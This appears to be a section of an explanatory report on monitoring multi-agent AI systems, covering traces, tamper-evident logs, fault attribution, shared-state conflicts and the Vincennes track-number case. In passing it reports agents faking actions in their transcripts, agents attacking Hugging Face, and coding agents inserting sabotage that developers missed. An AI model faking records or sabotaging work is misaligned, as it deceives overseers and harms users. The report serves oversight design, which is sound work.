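Ordinary tools matched the harness elsewhere too. In a simulated aircraft design, a long-established method repeated the calculations until the parts of the design agreed. It succeeded in all 86 cases with the same amount of work as the harness. A program that tracked which files depended on which sources also matched the harness in eight cases. Heng describes the harness with advanced mathematics (sheaves, groupoids and categories) but accepts that an ordinary tool is enough wherever it already records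 the deciding fact. An overseer can therefore use the central advice without adopting the framework.

### Replications and related results

*Global Coherence* is a single-author preprint, and no journal or conference appears to have reviewed it. Readers can check its proofs, and many of its mathematical results are standard, as Heng notes. The experiments are harder for outsiders to assess because Heng promises to release the code and run records later. Heng also ran the repeat of the hidden-event test on Claude models. No other group seems to have repeated the studies or published a detailed criticism of them.

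Heng is affiliated with Tote AI. Founderlodge's *Tote.ai* (2025) describes what appears to be the same company as a supplier of AI technology for petrol stations and convenience stores. Selling the kind of harness that the preprint recommends is not part of the company's known business.

Independent work by Kotawala (2026), *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, found a similar failure with probabilities in systems whose components each estimate part of a problem. For example, one component might give a parcel a 70% chance of arriving today, and another a 50% chance of arriving later. Each estimate is possible on its own, but they add up to 120%. In 1,876 groups of estimates from four language models, between 33% and 94% broke a rule of this kind, depending on the test. A mathematical correction solved the problem, but asking another language model to combine the estimates did not.

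The practical harm depends on who uses the estimates. Kotawala calculated the losses of someone who bet on them and found that correcting them had almost no benefit if the bettor already adjusted inconsistent probabilities. According to the listing for *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, when a system takes each estimate from one component, separate checks are enough exactly when the rules don't tie the components' estimates to each other.

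*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) gives a proof that agents can keep a whole system coherent through local checks, without a central controller, when they work with partial views of one shared memory and check their updates against common definitions. This seems to conflict with the example of the two agents with a budget of 10, but those agents had no shared memory connecting their views. A limit on their total spending would presumably have to be part of that memory or its definitions before a local check could enforce it.

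## Common traces: joining the records of several agents

To compare several agents' records, an overseer must first know which ones concern the same task. Engineers who run large websites have long had this problem, because loading one page can involve dozens of programs, each with its own log. They solve it with a *trace*, the linked records of every step taken for one task. Developers now use traces for AI agents too.

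### How a trace links the steps of a task

Each record in a trace contains identifiers for the whole task, the step, and the *parent step* that led to it. An agent that hands over work sends the identifiers of the task and its own step with the request. The receiving agent copies the task identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step, and records the sender's step as the parent. A program can then arrange the records as a tree without inferring the links from names or times.

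The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines a common format for these labels in *Trace Context*. Each request carries a line like this:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The line's four parts are the format version, the task's identifier, the sender's step and a set of flags. If the line is missing or damaged, the receiver starts a new trace.

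Suppose an orchestrator repairs the ordering service with help from the restoring agent and the installing agent. The last two columns give each record's trace and parent step, first when the identifier is lost at the second handoff and then when it is preserved.

| Step | Recorded by | What happens | Identifier lost | Identifier preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Takes on the repair | T1, no parent | T1, no parent |
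| 2 | Orchestrator | Asks for the database to be restored | T1, step 1 | T1, step 1 |
| 3 | Restoring agent | Restores Monday's backup | T1, step 2 | T1, step 2 |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Asks for version 5 to be installed | T1, step 1 | T1, step 1 |
| 5 | Installing agent | Installs version 5 | T2, no parent | T1, step 4 |
| 6 | Installing agent | Reads that version 5 needs Tuesday's data | T2, step 5 | T1, step 5 |

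In the first case, the orchestrator's second request goes through a message queue that drops the line, so the installing agent follows the rule and starts a new trace, T2. An overseer who looks up T1 finds Monday's backup but not the need for Tuesday's data. That need is recorded in T2, which looks like a separate, complete task.

A missing record can be easier to notice than a lost identifier. If the record of step 5 disappeared in the second case, step 6 would still list step 5 as its parent, so the overseer would see a gap. When the handoff loses the identifier, T2 has no gap, and the only clue is in T1, where step 4 is a request with nothing beneath it. A program can list such requests and search for the traces they should have led to.

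Preserving the identifier puts all six records in one tree, but the overseer still has to notice that step 3 conflicts with step 6. The tree also doesn't show whether the restoration or the installation came first, because they are on separate branches. Vector clocks wouldn't show the order either unless a chain of messages connected the two. If the installation depended on the restoration, a single parent link couldn't represent both that dependency and the orchestrator's request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools produce traces, therefore allows extra links between steps.

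OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents, which it still labelled as under development in 2025. They standardize the names of actions, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and the fields for the agent, the model and the conversation. Recording the text of messages is off by default because the text can be long or sensitive. With the default settings, even a perfectly joined trace might show that the agent read a file at step 6 but not that the file mentioned Tuesday's data.

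### Track numbers on the USS Vincennes

An identifier also has to be unique. The W3C format gives each task 32 hexadecimal digits, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ identifiers. If agents pick them at random, the chance of any duplicate among a trillion tasks is about one in 680 trillion. With four decimal digits, 120 tasks would be enough for an even chance of a duplicate.

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. A reused four-digit number may have contributed to the shootdown. The crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing on a normal commercial route, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

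*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes the report that the airliner was descending to a change of track number. The ship's computer had first labelled the airliner 4474. It then adopted 4131, the number another American ship had given the same aircraft, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

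The official investigation supports part of this account. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) records that the Vincennes reported the airliner to other ships as 4474 at 06:47 GMT, and that some operators were following it as 4131 a minute later. At 06:52 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got the data of an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, when the airliner was about 20 to 25 miles from the ship. Unlike Cox, Fogarty describes 4131 as the number that the Vincennes gave the airliner on first detecting it.

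But the investigation doesn't confirm that anyone gave the captain the other aircraft's data. The published timeline, which has passages removed, contains no question about 4474. Fogarty also concludes that no "track crossover" occurred on the data link between the ships, because he found that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That finding doesn't show whether 4474 passed from one aircraft to another.

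The other evidence is mixed. The ship's message after the shootdown gave the target's speed as 445 knots, close to the distant aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 385. However, it also gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traces to the airliner's fall after the missiles hit. The timing also fits poorly, because 4474 had disappeared from the system by about 06:53:45, when the false altitude reports to the captain were only beginning.

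Fogarty suggests that an operator may have confused altitude with range, which was actually falling. *The Vicennes incident*, a later study from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls the swapped numbers "one possible explanation", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. A correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one fact would have determined the captain's decision.

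The investigators are more certain about a reading that had no track number attached. An operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The symbol moved away, but his IFF readout stayed pointed at the airport and picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. The ship's main computer, which did tie IFF codes to track numbers, held only a civilian code for the airliner.

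The Vincennes's radio warnings had a similar weakness. They addressed an unknown aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could not easily tell whom the ship meant. Fogarty recommended that warnings include the aircraft's civilian IFF code, which its pilot would recognise.

The US military later adopted the rule that every object in its shared air picture has exactly one track number, as part of the Single Integrated Air Picture, a programme that began in 1998. This rule would have prevented the Vincennes from using two numbers for one airliner. To prevent confusion from reuse, a number must also not pass to a new object while anyone might still associate it with the old one. The same applies to agent names when a harness gives a new agent the name of one that has finished.

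### Logs that reveal alteration

Even with the right identifiers, records can mislead if someone changes them afterwards. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. A *hash chain* lets readers check that nobody has. It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. There is no practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

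*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)*

If someone changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the third of six entries, the third fingerprint and all later ones change. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints, so the overseer has to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. An overseer who saved the sixth fingerprint will see that the recalculated one differs. Entries added after the last saved fingerprint remain unprotected.

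Checking a chain means working through all its entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates, instead arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so a reader needs only about 20 of them to confirm that a particular entry is among a million.

None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. A hash chain would have preserved the faked actions in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents along with the real ones. The record of an action should therefore come from something the agent doesn't control. For example, the database server can log which backup it loaded, and the harness can log which commands it ran. The harness should also attach the trace's identifiers, since an agent that sets its own identifiers could file an action under another task.

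The Vincennes's tapes, which its operators didn't control, recorded the data on every track second by second. They show the airliner climbing until the missiles hit, although four crew members believed it was descending. Crowe noted that the four may not have reached that belief independently. Investigators couldn't extract the data from the ship's display system, so they never learned what the captain and two senior officers had called up on their consoles. That data might have shown whether anyone looked up track 4474.

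### Finding the faulty step

Even when a trace is complete and accurate, someone has to find the mistake in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

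The experts also found some logs hard to judge, and the definition can lead to odd verdicts. In the ordering-service example, the repair would have succeeded if the orchestrator had asked for Tuesday's backup in step 2. By this definition the orchestrator is at fault, even if it had no way of knowing what version 5 needed. An overseer who wants to prevent a repeat would learn more by asking why the requirement didn't reach the orchestrator.

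Errors are still hard to find when traces use a standard format. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) gave models 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format and asked them to find each error and name its type. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 11%.

Training can help. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained on successful runs with a planted error and on failed runs that its developers replayed with individual steps corrected. On Who&When, the model outperformed Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%. All these scores come from models of 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. Replaying a run with one step changed gives better evidence than a reader's opinion, but it's possible only where repeating the task does no harm.

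People can also miss faults in agents' work. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% failed to detect it. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it. These figures aren't comparable with the models' scores, because the developers were trying to get work done and didn't know there was a fault to find.

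### Cost, privacy and company boundaries

Recording everything agents do can be too expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, check their credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, though they don't estimate the cost.

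Anthropic's filters for policy violations at first increased the computation needed to run its models by 23%. Anthropic cut this increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on suspicious cases.

Network engineers save money by recording a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. This works for measuring traffic, but an overseer who kept one trace in 1,000 would almost always miss a rare failure. The W3C format has a flag that shows whether the sender is recording, so agents can record or skip the same tasks and avoid leaving partial traces. A system can also wait until each task ends and keep only the traces of failed tasks, but that wouldn't catch the ordering-service failure, because every step reported success.

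Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding by risk instead, monitoring an agent that runs compliance checks on loans more closely than one that summarises meetings. Some object that companies should restrict agents rather than monitor them, and Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions are worthwhile but prevent only failures that someone has foreseen.

Joining records also joins the personal information in them. In the bank's case, one trace could contain a customer's identity documents, credit history and compliance flags, which separate systems previously held. Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to include, from the start, rules on what a trace contains, who can see it and how long the company keeps it.

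A company can keep a log that nobody can edit and still delete personal data if it stores the text elsewhere and puts only the text's fingerprint in the chain. Deleting the text then doesn't break the chain. Someone could still work out easily guessed text, such as a date of birth, from its fingerprint, so the company has to add a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint and delete that value along with the text.

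The bank's records are also spread across companies that don't share them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by who governs the agents. A single organisation may govern them all, several organisations may follow agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first setting, the organisation can order every agent to pass on a trace's identifier. In the second, it needs the other organisations to agree, and in the third, it can't count on strangers to cooperate.

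Companies may also have good reason to break a trace, because an attacker could send false identifiers to disrupt the system. The W3C format lets them discard incoming identifiers at the edge of their network. The receiving company can then start a new trace and store the old identifier as a link, so the two companies can still join their records after an incident. Such a link would not have helped much when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since an intruder has no reason to send the right identifier.

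### Supervising several coding agents at once

Agents produce records much faster than people can read them. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three such agents together would write roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as their overseer could read.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also weakens the skills it requires. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who seldom need to intervene lose track of the situation. Their position paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but if they are right, giving an overseer more to read could make oversight worse.

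ParallelPilot is meant to direct the overseer's attention. Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen, and one couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window.

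The tool has three parts:

- A planning interface looks for tasks that would change the same file or that need another task's result, and suggests an order.
- A logger stores the full record of each session, a medium-length account and a short summary.
- A dashboard shows each agent's status, highlights questions and finished work, and links to the agent's own window.

The planning interface is most relevant to the ordering-service example because it looks for dependencies before the agents start. The logger copies conversations from the coding tool's database, and a language model condenses them. The developer therefore reads the model's condensed version of the coding tool's records, which may differ from what the agent did.

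In the main study, 16 developers each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary tools. The ordinary tools were the command-line and chat versions of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Each project had six tasks and a limit of 20 minutes. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and project. The last four rows of the table are the developers' own ratings from 1 to 7.

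| Average result | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Successfully redirected the agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

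Developers completed tasks 63% faster with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it. The last two differences were not statistically significant. A study of only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement in control, but any such improvement was clearly smaller than the improvement in noticing what the agents were doing. In Endsley's terms, the tool helped most with perception. One developer preferred the ordinary tools, partly because the summaries left them "not thinking as hard" about the code's details.

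The speed figures are weak evidence of the quality of the work. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes for each completed task, but neither group had to review or merge code. The study also can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the planning interface or the dashboard. Developers rated the logs as the least useful feature, at 5.09 out of 7, compared with 6.88 for the dashboard. Logs might matter more in a project that lasts for weeks, because developers would have time to forget what each agent did.

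All the participants worked at the company that built the tool, and 15 of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Long and colleagues conclude that a high-level overview needs an easy way back to the underlying evidence. A trace can provide one if each line of the summary links to the steps it describes.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

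The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records. High-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

The Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.

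Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

The Act doesn't require a shared identifier, so two companies could both comply and still have logs that nobody can join. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do everything that oversight requires of them.

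## Shared state: letting several agents read and write one record

A trace helps an overseer reconstruct what agents have already done. *Shared state*, a store of current facts that several agents read and change, can help the agents while they are still working. If the restoring agent had written "database: Monday's data" in such a store, the installing agent could have read it before installing version 5.

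The idea goes back at least to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. Its separate programs specialised in sounds, syllables, words or phrases. They read and wrote guesses on a common data structure, the *blackboard*, instead of calling each other. One program could use a guessed syllable to suggest a word, and another could then check whether that word fitted the words around it. Every guess had a rating, which helped a scheduler choose the next program to run.

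*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) notes that some systems now give language-model agents a blackboard too. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in 2026 served a similar purpose, though it had no scheduler. Hearsay-II could keep several competing guesses about the same sound, but a stock count needs a single current value. Agents that change that value at the same time can overwrite each other's changes.

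### Lost updates and version checks

Suppose one agent handles the shop's web orders and another handles its phone orders. Both read in the stock record that there are ten lamps. The web agent sells three and writes 7. The phone agent sells four, subtracts them from the ten it read earlier, and overwrites the 7 with 6, although only three lamps remain. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. Both agents can report their sales truthfully, but an overseer who looks only at the record will offer customers three lamps that don't exist.

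A version check prevents this. The record's version number goes up with every change, and an agent must state which version it read before it can write.

| Step | Without a version check | With a version check |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the stock | 10 | 10, version 1 |
| The web agent writes 7 | 7 | 7, version 2 |
| The phone agent writes 6, based on version 1 | 6 | Refused, still 7, version 2 |
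| The phone agent reads again and subtracts 4 | – | 3, version 3 |

The agents could also send "subtract 3" and "subtract 4" instead of new totals, and the record would end at 3 in either order. But if the connection fails and the phone agent repeats its instruction, the shop may subtract the same four lamps twice, whereas repeating "write 6" would change nothing.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper on coordinating agents through a common server, points out that HTTP has offered version checks since 1999. Agents don't necessarily use them, though. When Khan had four agents write to one record at the same time without a check, they silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

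Before an agent saves a change, the system may need to check whether anything the agent read has changed, not just the record being saved. In Khan's main example, several agents repair Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent writes a database script and another writes tests, both after reading a shared description that names PostgreSQL as the database. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite, but the first two finish their work for PostgreSQL and save it. A version check on the script and the tests misses the mistake because no one else has touched those files.

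Searches are harder to check. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that searches a program for uses of a setting, finds none, and deletes the setting. Meanwhile, another agent sees the setting and starts using it in a different file. If the deletion comes second, the deleting agent has no outdated record to check, because its search found nothing. The system would have to save the search and run it again.

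### Taking turns, dividing the work or merging copies

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrated this kind of failure on a live cluster of servers. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software. A repair agent listed the affected services and set out to fix them. Meanwhile, a release agent prepared a trial copy of one of these services to receive a small share of customers' requests later.

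The release agent read the service's version before the repair, so it built the trial copy from the bad version. The repair agent had made its list before the trial copy existed, so it didn't fix the copy. Both agents reported success. An overseer would conclude that the bad version was gone, and no alarm would sound until the next release sent customers to the trial copy.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial copy would have ended up with the good version. Lyu and colleagues consider simultaneous work correct only if the agents could have produced the same result by working one after another, in some order. Database engineers call this property *serializability*.

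Lyu and colleagues blame the timing and argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently. That seems too strong, because the repair agent's final check listed the trial copy. The agent judged the copy to be outside its task, and a more careful agent might have looked at the copy's version.

Taking turns solves the problem but gives up the time that working in parallel saves. Another approach is to divide what each agent may write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, tells agents in a team to work on separate sets of files. This wouldn't have helped on the cluster, because the trouble came from what the agents read. Their writes didn't overlap, since the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one.

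Agents can also work on separate copies and merge them at the end. Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, flags places where two agents changed the same lines, but not cases where a change in one file breaks another. A person or model reviewing the merged code may catch those, but has to work out what each agent intended from the code alone. Automatic merging rules are reliable only for changes that can happen in any order, such as two subtractions from a stock count. Separate copies don't work for a live cluster, because nobody can make one for each agent or merge them afterwards.

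Even a merge that passes every test can be wrong. Mraz and colleagues describe two agents that edit the same test file. The merge keeps one agent's test setup and hides the other's. The tests still pass, but some no longer check what their author intended.

### How CoAgent repairs outdated work

Databases usually prevent these conflicts either by locking a record so that other operations must wait, or by letting all operations proceed and restarting any that relied on outdated values. Both methods suit operations that take milliseconds. An agent may think for minutes and read hundreds of files, so locks block other agents for a long time and restarting wastes a lot of work.

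CoAgent instead relies on an agent's ability to judge whether a change matters and to repair only the affected part of its work. It follows four rules:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order.
2. When an agent reads a record, it gets the value it would have seen if the agents had worked in that order. It doesn't see changes by later agents.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If they arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent corrects the record, if necessary by undoing some writes and applying them again.
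4. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether to repair its work.

Suppose the web agent comes before the phone agent in this order. Both read a stock of 10, and the phone agent writes 6 first. When the web agent then writes 7, CoAgent leaves the record at 6, because the phone agent's total comes later in the order. It also notifies the phone agent that the web agent left 7 lamps. The phone agent subtracts its own 4 from 7 and corrects the record to 3.

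Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise the agents might never finish. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. Working at the same time, they both write 4. If each then gets a notice of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on forever. If the agent setting *x* comes first in the order, it writes 4 and stops, and the other agent corrects *y* to 2.

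On the cluster, the approaches compared as follows:

| Approach | Time | Trial copy's version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 s | Good | Each agent saw the other's finished work or left work that the other could correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | Both agents reported success |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Good | Each agent waited for the other, so the release agent had to start again |
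| Check at the end | 63.7 s | Good | The release agent failed the check and repeated all its work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | The release agent received a notice and changed one setting |

Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times each. On average, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locks were only 1.04 times as fast, and checking at the end was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. The researchers designed every pair to produce a conflict, so that figure doesn't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. No test had more than two agents working at once, so the results don't show how well the method works with a large team.

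CoAgent's correctness was about 5% below that of having agents take turns. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received the notice but wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues' proof that CoAgent's results are serializable assumes that agents judge every notice correctly. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders made a comparable mistake when they understood an alert but let the run continue.

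The proof also assumes that every action goes through tools that declare what they read and change. An ordinary command line doesn't do this, so CoAgent has a separate agent build suitable tools. That agent may inspect the system but not change it. Each tool saves whatever it would need to undo its action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. An email or a payment can't be undone, so CoAgent holds it back until every earlier agent has finished.

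### How S-Bus works out what an agent has read

S-Bus, which Khan released in May 2026, tracks what each agent has read without requiring agents or tools to declare anything. Agents request shared records from a server, which logs the version of each record it sends to each agent. When an agent tries to save its work, S-Bus checks whether any other record in that agent's log has changed. In the Django example, it would reject the script and the tests, and both agents would read the new description and rewrite their work for SQLite.

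This log misses records that an agent uses from memory. An agent may request the database description once and rely on it for the rest of the conversation. In Khan's main test, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared records matched a request in the same step. Keeping the log for the whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the records that agents claimed to have used. But agents often claimed to have used records that they hadn't, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

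In another test, agents planned data-processing systems. Without S-Bus's checks, 590 of 639 saves came from agents whose view of the shared records no longer matched the current versions. With the checks, none of 638 did. This is largely by design, since the server rejects such saves, and it doesn't show that the plans improved.

Khan's tests of quality are less encouraging. When each agent had its own record to write, a language model judged the results coherent in all the runs, whether or not the agents had worked from outdated information. When all the agents wrote to a single record, the model found contradictions in every run with S-Bus and in 85.6% of runs without it. Without the checks, agents overwrote each other's work, which removed some of the contradictions. S-Bus kept every contribution, including those that conflicted. Preventing lost updates therefore doesn't ensure a coherent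 result, and Khan recommends S-Bus only when each agent has its own record to write.

### State footprints and outside services

CoAgent and S-Bus each protect the records that pass through them. Mraz and colleagues want an orchestrator to track a task's whole *state footprint*, meaning everything the task reads or changes. They divide this state into three kinds:

- Only the agent can see its own context and unsaved files. If it crashes, nobody can recreate its reasoning exactly.
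- The orchestrator can see and restore its own plan and the status of each task.
- Code repositories, databases and outside services are visible to many users. The orchestrator can't always undo what its agents do there.

Suppose an agent books a courier through another company's website. The courier may set off before the orchestrator discovers that the shop has no lamps to send. Cancelling the booking doesn't recover the time or the fee. If the company's reply is lost and the agent books again, the company may send two couriers unless it can recognise the repeated request.

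Mraz and colleagues therefore want outside services to change as well. Services would accept an identifier for each task, much like the one in a trace, and let an orchestrator use it to cancel everything the task did. They would treat an agent's changes as provisional until the agent confirmed them. They would also declare which actions are safe to repeat and which they can reverse. A courier company may have little reason to adopt these proposals.

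| Approach | What it can see | What stays outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| CoAgent | Actions through its tools, and the records those tools declare | Changes by people or programs that bypass the tools, and undeclared side effects |
| S-Bus | Requests to read or save records on its server | Facts that agents remember or learn elsewhere, and new records that would change a search's result |
| State footprints (proposed) | The orchestrator's plan, each agent's inputs and its tool calls | An agent's private reasoning, and what other users do in outside services unless those services report it |

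None of these approaches would have reliably connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened outside any system the two companies shared. Khan also assumes that agents don't send false version numbers, which is hard to rely on after some of OpenAI's agents faked actions in their transcripts.

Mraz and colleagues haven't built their orchestrator, but they tested the problem on four coding tasks. In the most relevant one, agents removed an old option from Django. Running some of the work in parallel cut the time by about 40% but produced incorrect code. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which found the missing dependencies. The new plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as having the agents take turns. Knowing the dependencies is therefore useful, but the planner found them only after the first plan had failed.

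The result was different for the easiest task, whose instructions already described the cause of the fault and the files to change. Agents without any coordination corrected each other's early mistakes and finished up to 2.4 times as fast as agents taking turns. Tracking every read may therefore be unnecessary when the instructions already contain the important dependencies.

### How common these faults are

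*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' failures into 14 types, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The current version covers 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. A language model labelled most of the traces. Problems with the system's design account for 44.2% of the failures.

Papers about shared state often cite MAST as evidence that the problem is common, but the taxonomy has no type for a lost update or a stale read. The closest type may be loss of conversation history, at 2.8% of failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 0.8% for agents withholding information and 1.9% for agents ignoring what others told them. It presents these figures as results from its own runs, though they seem to be MAST's.

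Lyu and colleagues instead cite a much broader category, "inter-agent misalignment", which they put at more than a third of failures. Its share was 36.94% in the first version of MAST, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still uses this number. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the later figure of 32.3%. The category also includes agents that wander off their task or fail to ask for clarification, problems that a version check wouldn't fix.

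Other citations match their source less closely. Khan cites MAST for the claim that consistency errors cause 23% to 31% of failures in LangGraph, but LangGraph isn't one of the seven frameworks that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of MAST's failure types as "state desynchronization", although Cemri and colleagues call it information withholding. The two terms differ in meaning, because an agent can withhold a fact even if every shared record is up to date.

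MAST's low figures don't prove that shared-state faults are rare either. In the cluster example, both agents' transcripts end in success, so someone labelling them might find no failure unless they also checked the trial copy's version.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' problem reports from 21 popular projects. From 22,848 closed reports, it kept 944 that concerned the use of several agents. Problems with memory and shared state made up 14.7% of these, second only to problems with running and coordinating the agents.

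In the memory and state category, the most common problems were lost context, with 42 reports, and inconsistent state, with 36. In one project, a team's shared context disappeared whenever the next agent took over. In another, an agent often couldn't see what the previous agent had stored. Some agents' contributions to that second project were also missing after they had worked in parallel, which looks like a lost update.

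Together, the 78 reports make up about 8% of the 944. The study is good evidence that these faults occur in practice, but the 8% doesn't measure how often an overseer should expect them. Nobody counted how many times the software ran without trouble, and developers can't report silent faults they never noticed. The reports also date from before mid-November 2025, so later versions may have fixed some of the causes.

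### The cost of keeping agents up to date

Besides slowing agents down, shared state can use many tokens. Parakhin considers five agents that each take 50 steps and share a planning document of 8,192 tokens. If every agent receives the whole document at every step, together they read 5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged since the last step.

The alternative is to send a short notice when the document changes and let agents fetch it when they next need it. Suppose the document changes five times, and each agent fetches it once at the start and once after every change. The five agents then read 5 × 6 × 8,192 = 245,760 tokens, a saving of 88%. In Parakhin's simulations, this approach saved between 84% and 95%, depending on how often the shared documents changed.

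The simulations didn't test whether agents did their tasks well. The saving also depends on agents keeping documents outside their context and looking them up only when necessary. If a system puts the full document into every prompt, the notices save nothing. An agent that receives a notice but doesn't fetch the new version will still make decisions based on stale facts.

### Shared errors and independent checks

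A wrong entry in an agent's private notes misleads one agent, but in a shared record it can mislead everyone who reads it. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that an old entry can override a fresh observation if nothing marks it as expired. An attacker's false entry can also take effect long after the attacker has left.

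Correcting a wrong entry may not be enough, because agents may already have acted on it. If the stock record wrongly shows ten lamps, changing it to three doesn't cancel the orders that agents accepted in the meantime. Mraz and colleagues want the orchestrator to track which decisions depended on an entry so it can find and repair those decisions. This works only for reads the orchestrator can see.

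Sharing a record also weakens checks. Suppose two checkers inspect the same work, and each misses 10% of faults. Together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if the second checker copies the first one's verdict. If the second checker copies half the time and checks independently otherwise, they miss 5.5%.

A note in the shared record that reads "checked, no faults found" may make even a diligent second checker look less carefully. The same danger exists when people share a display. In 2003, the lack of alarms at FirstEnergy led AEP to doubt its own correct report of a line failure.

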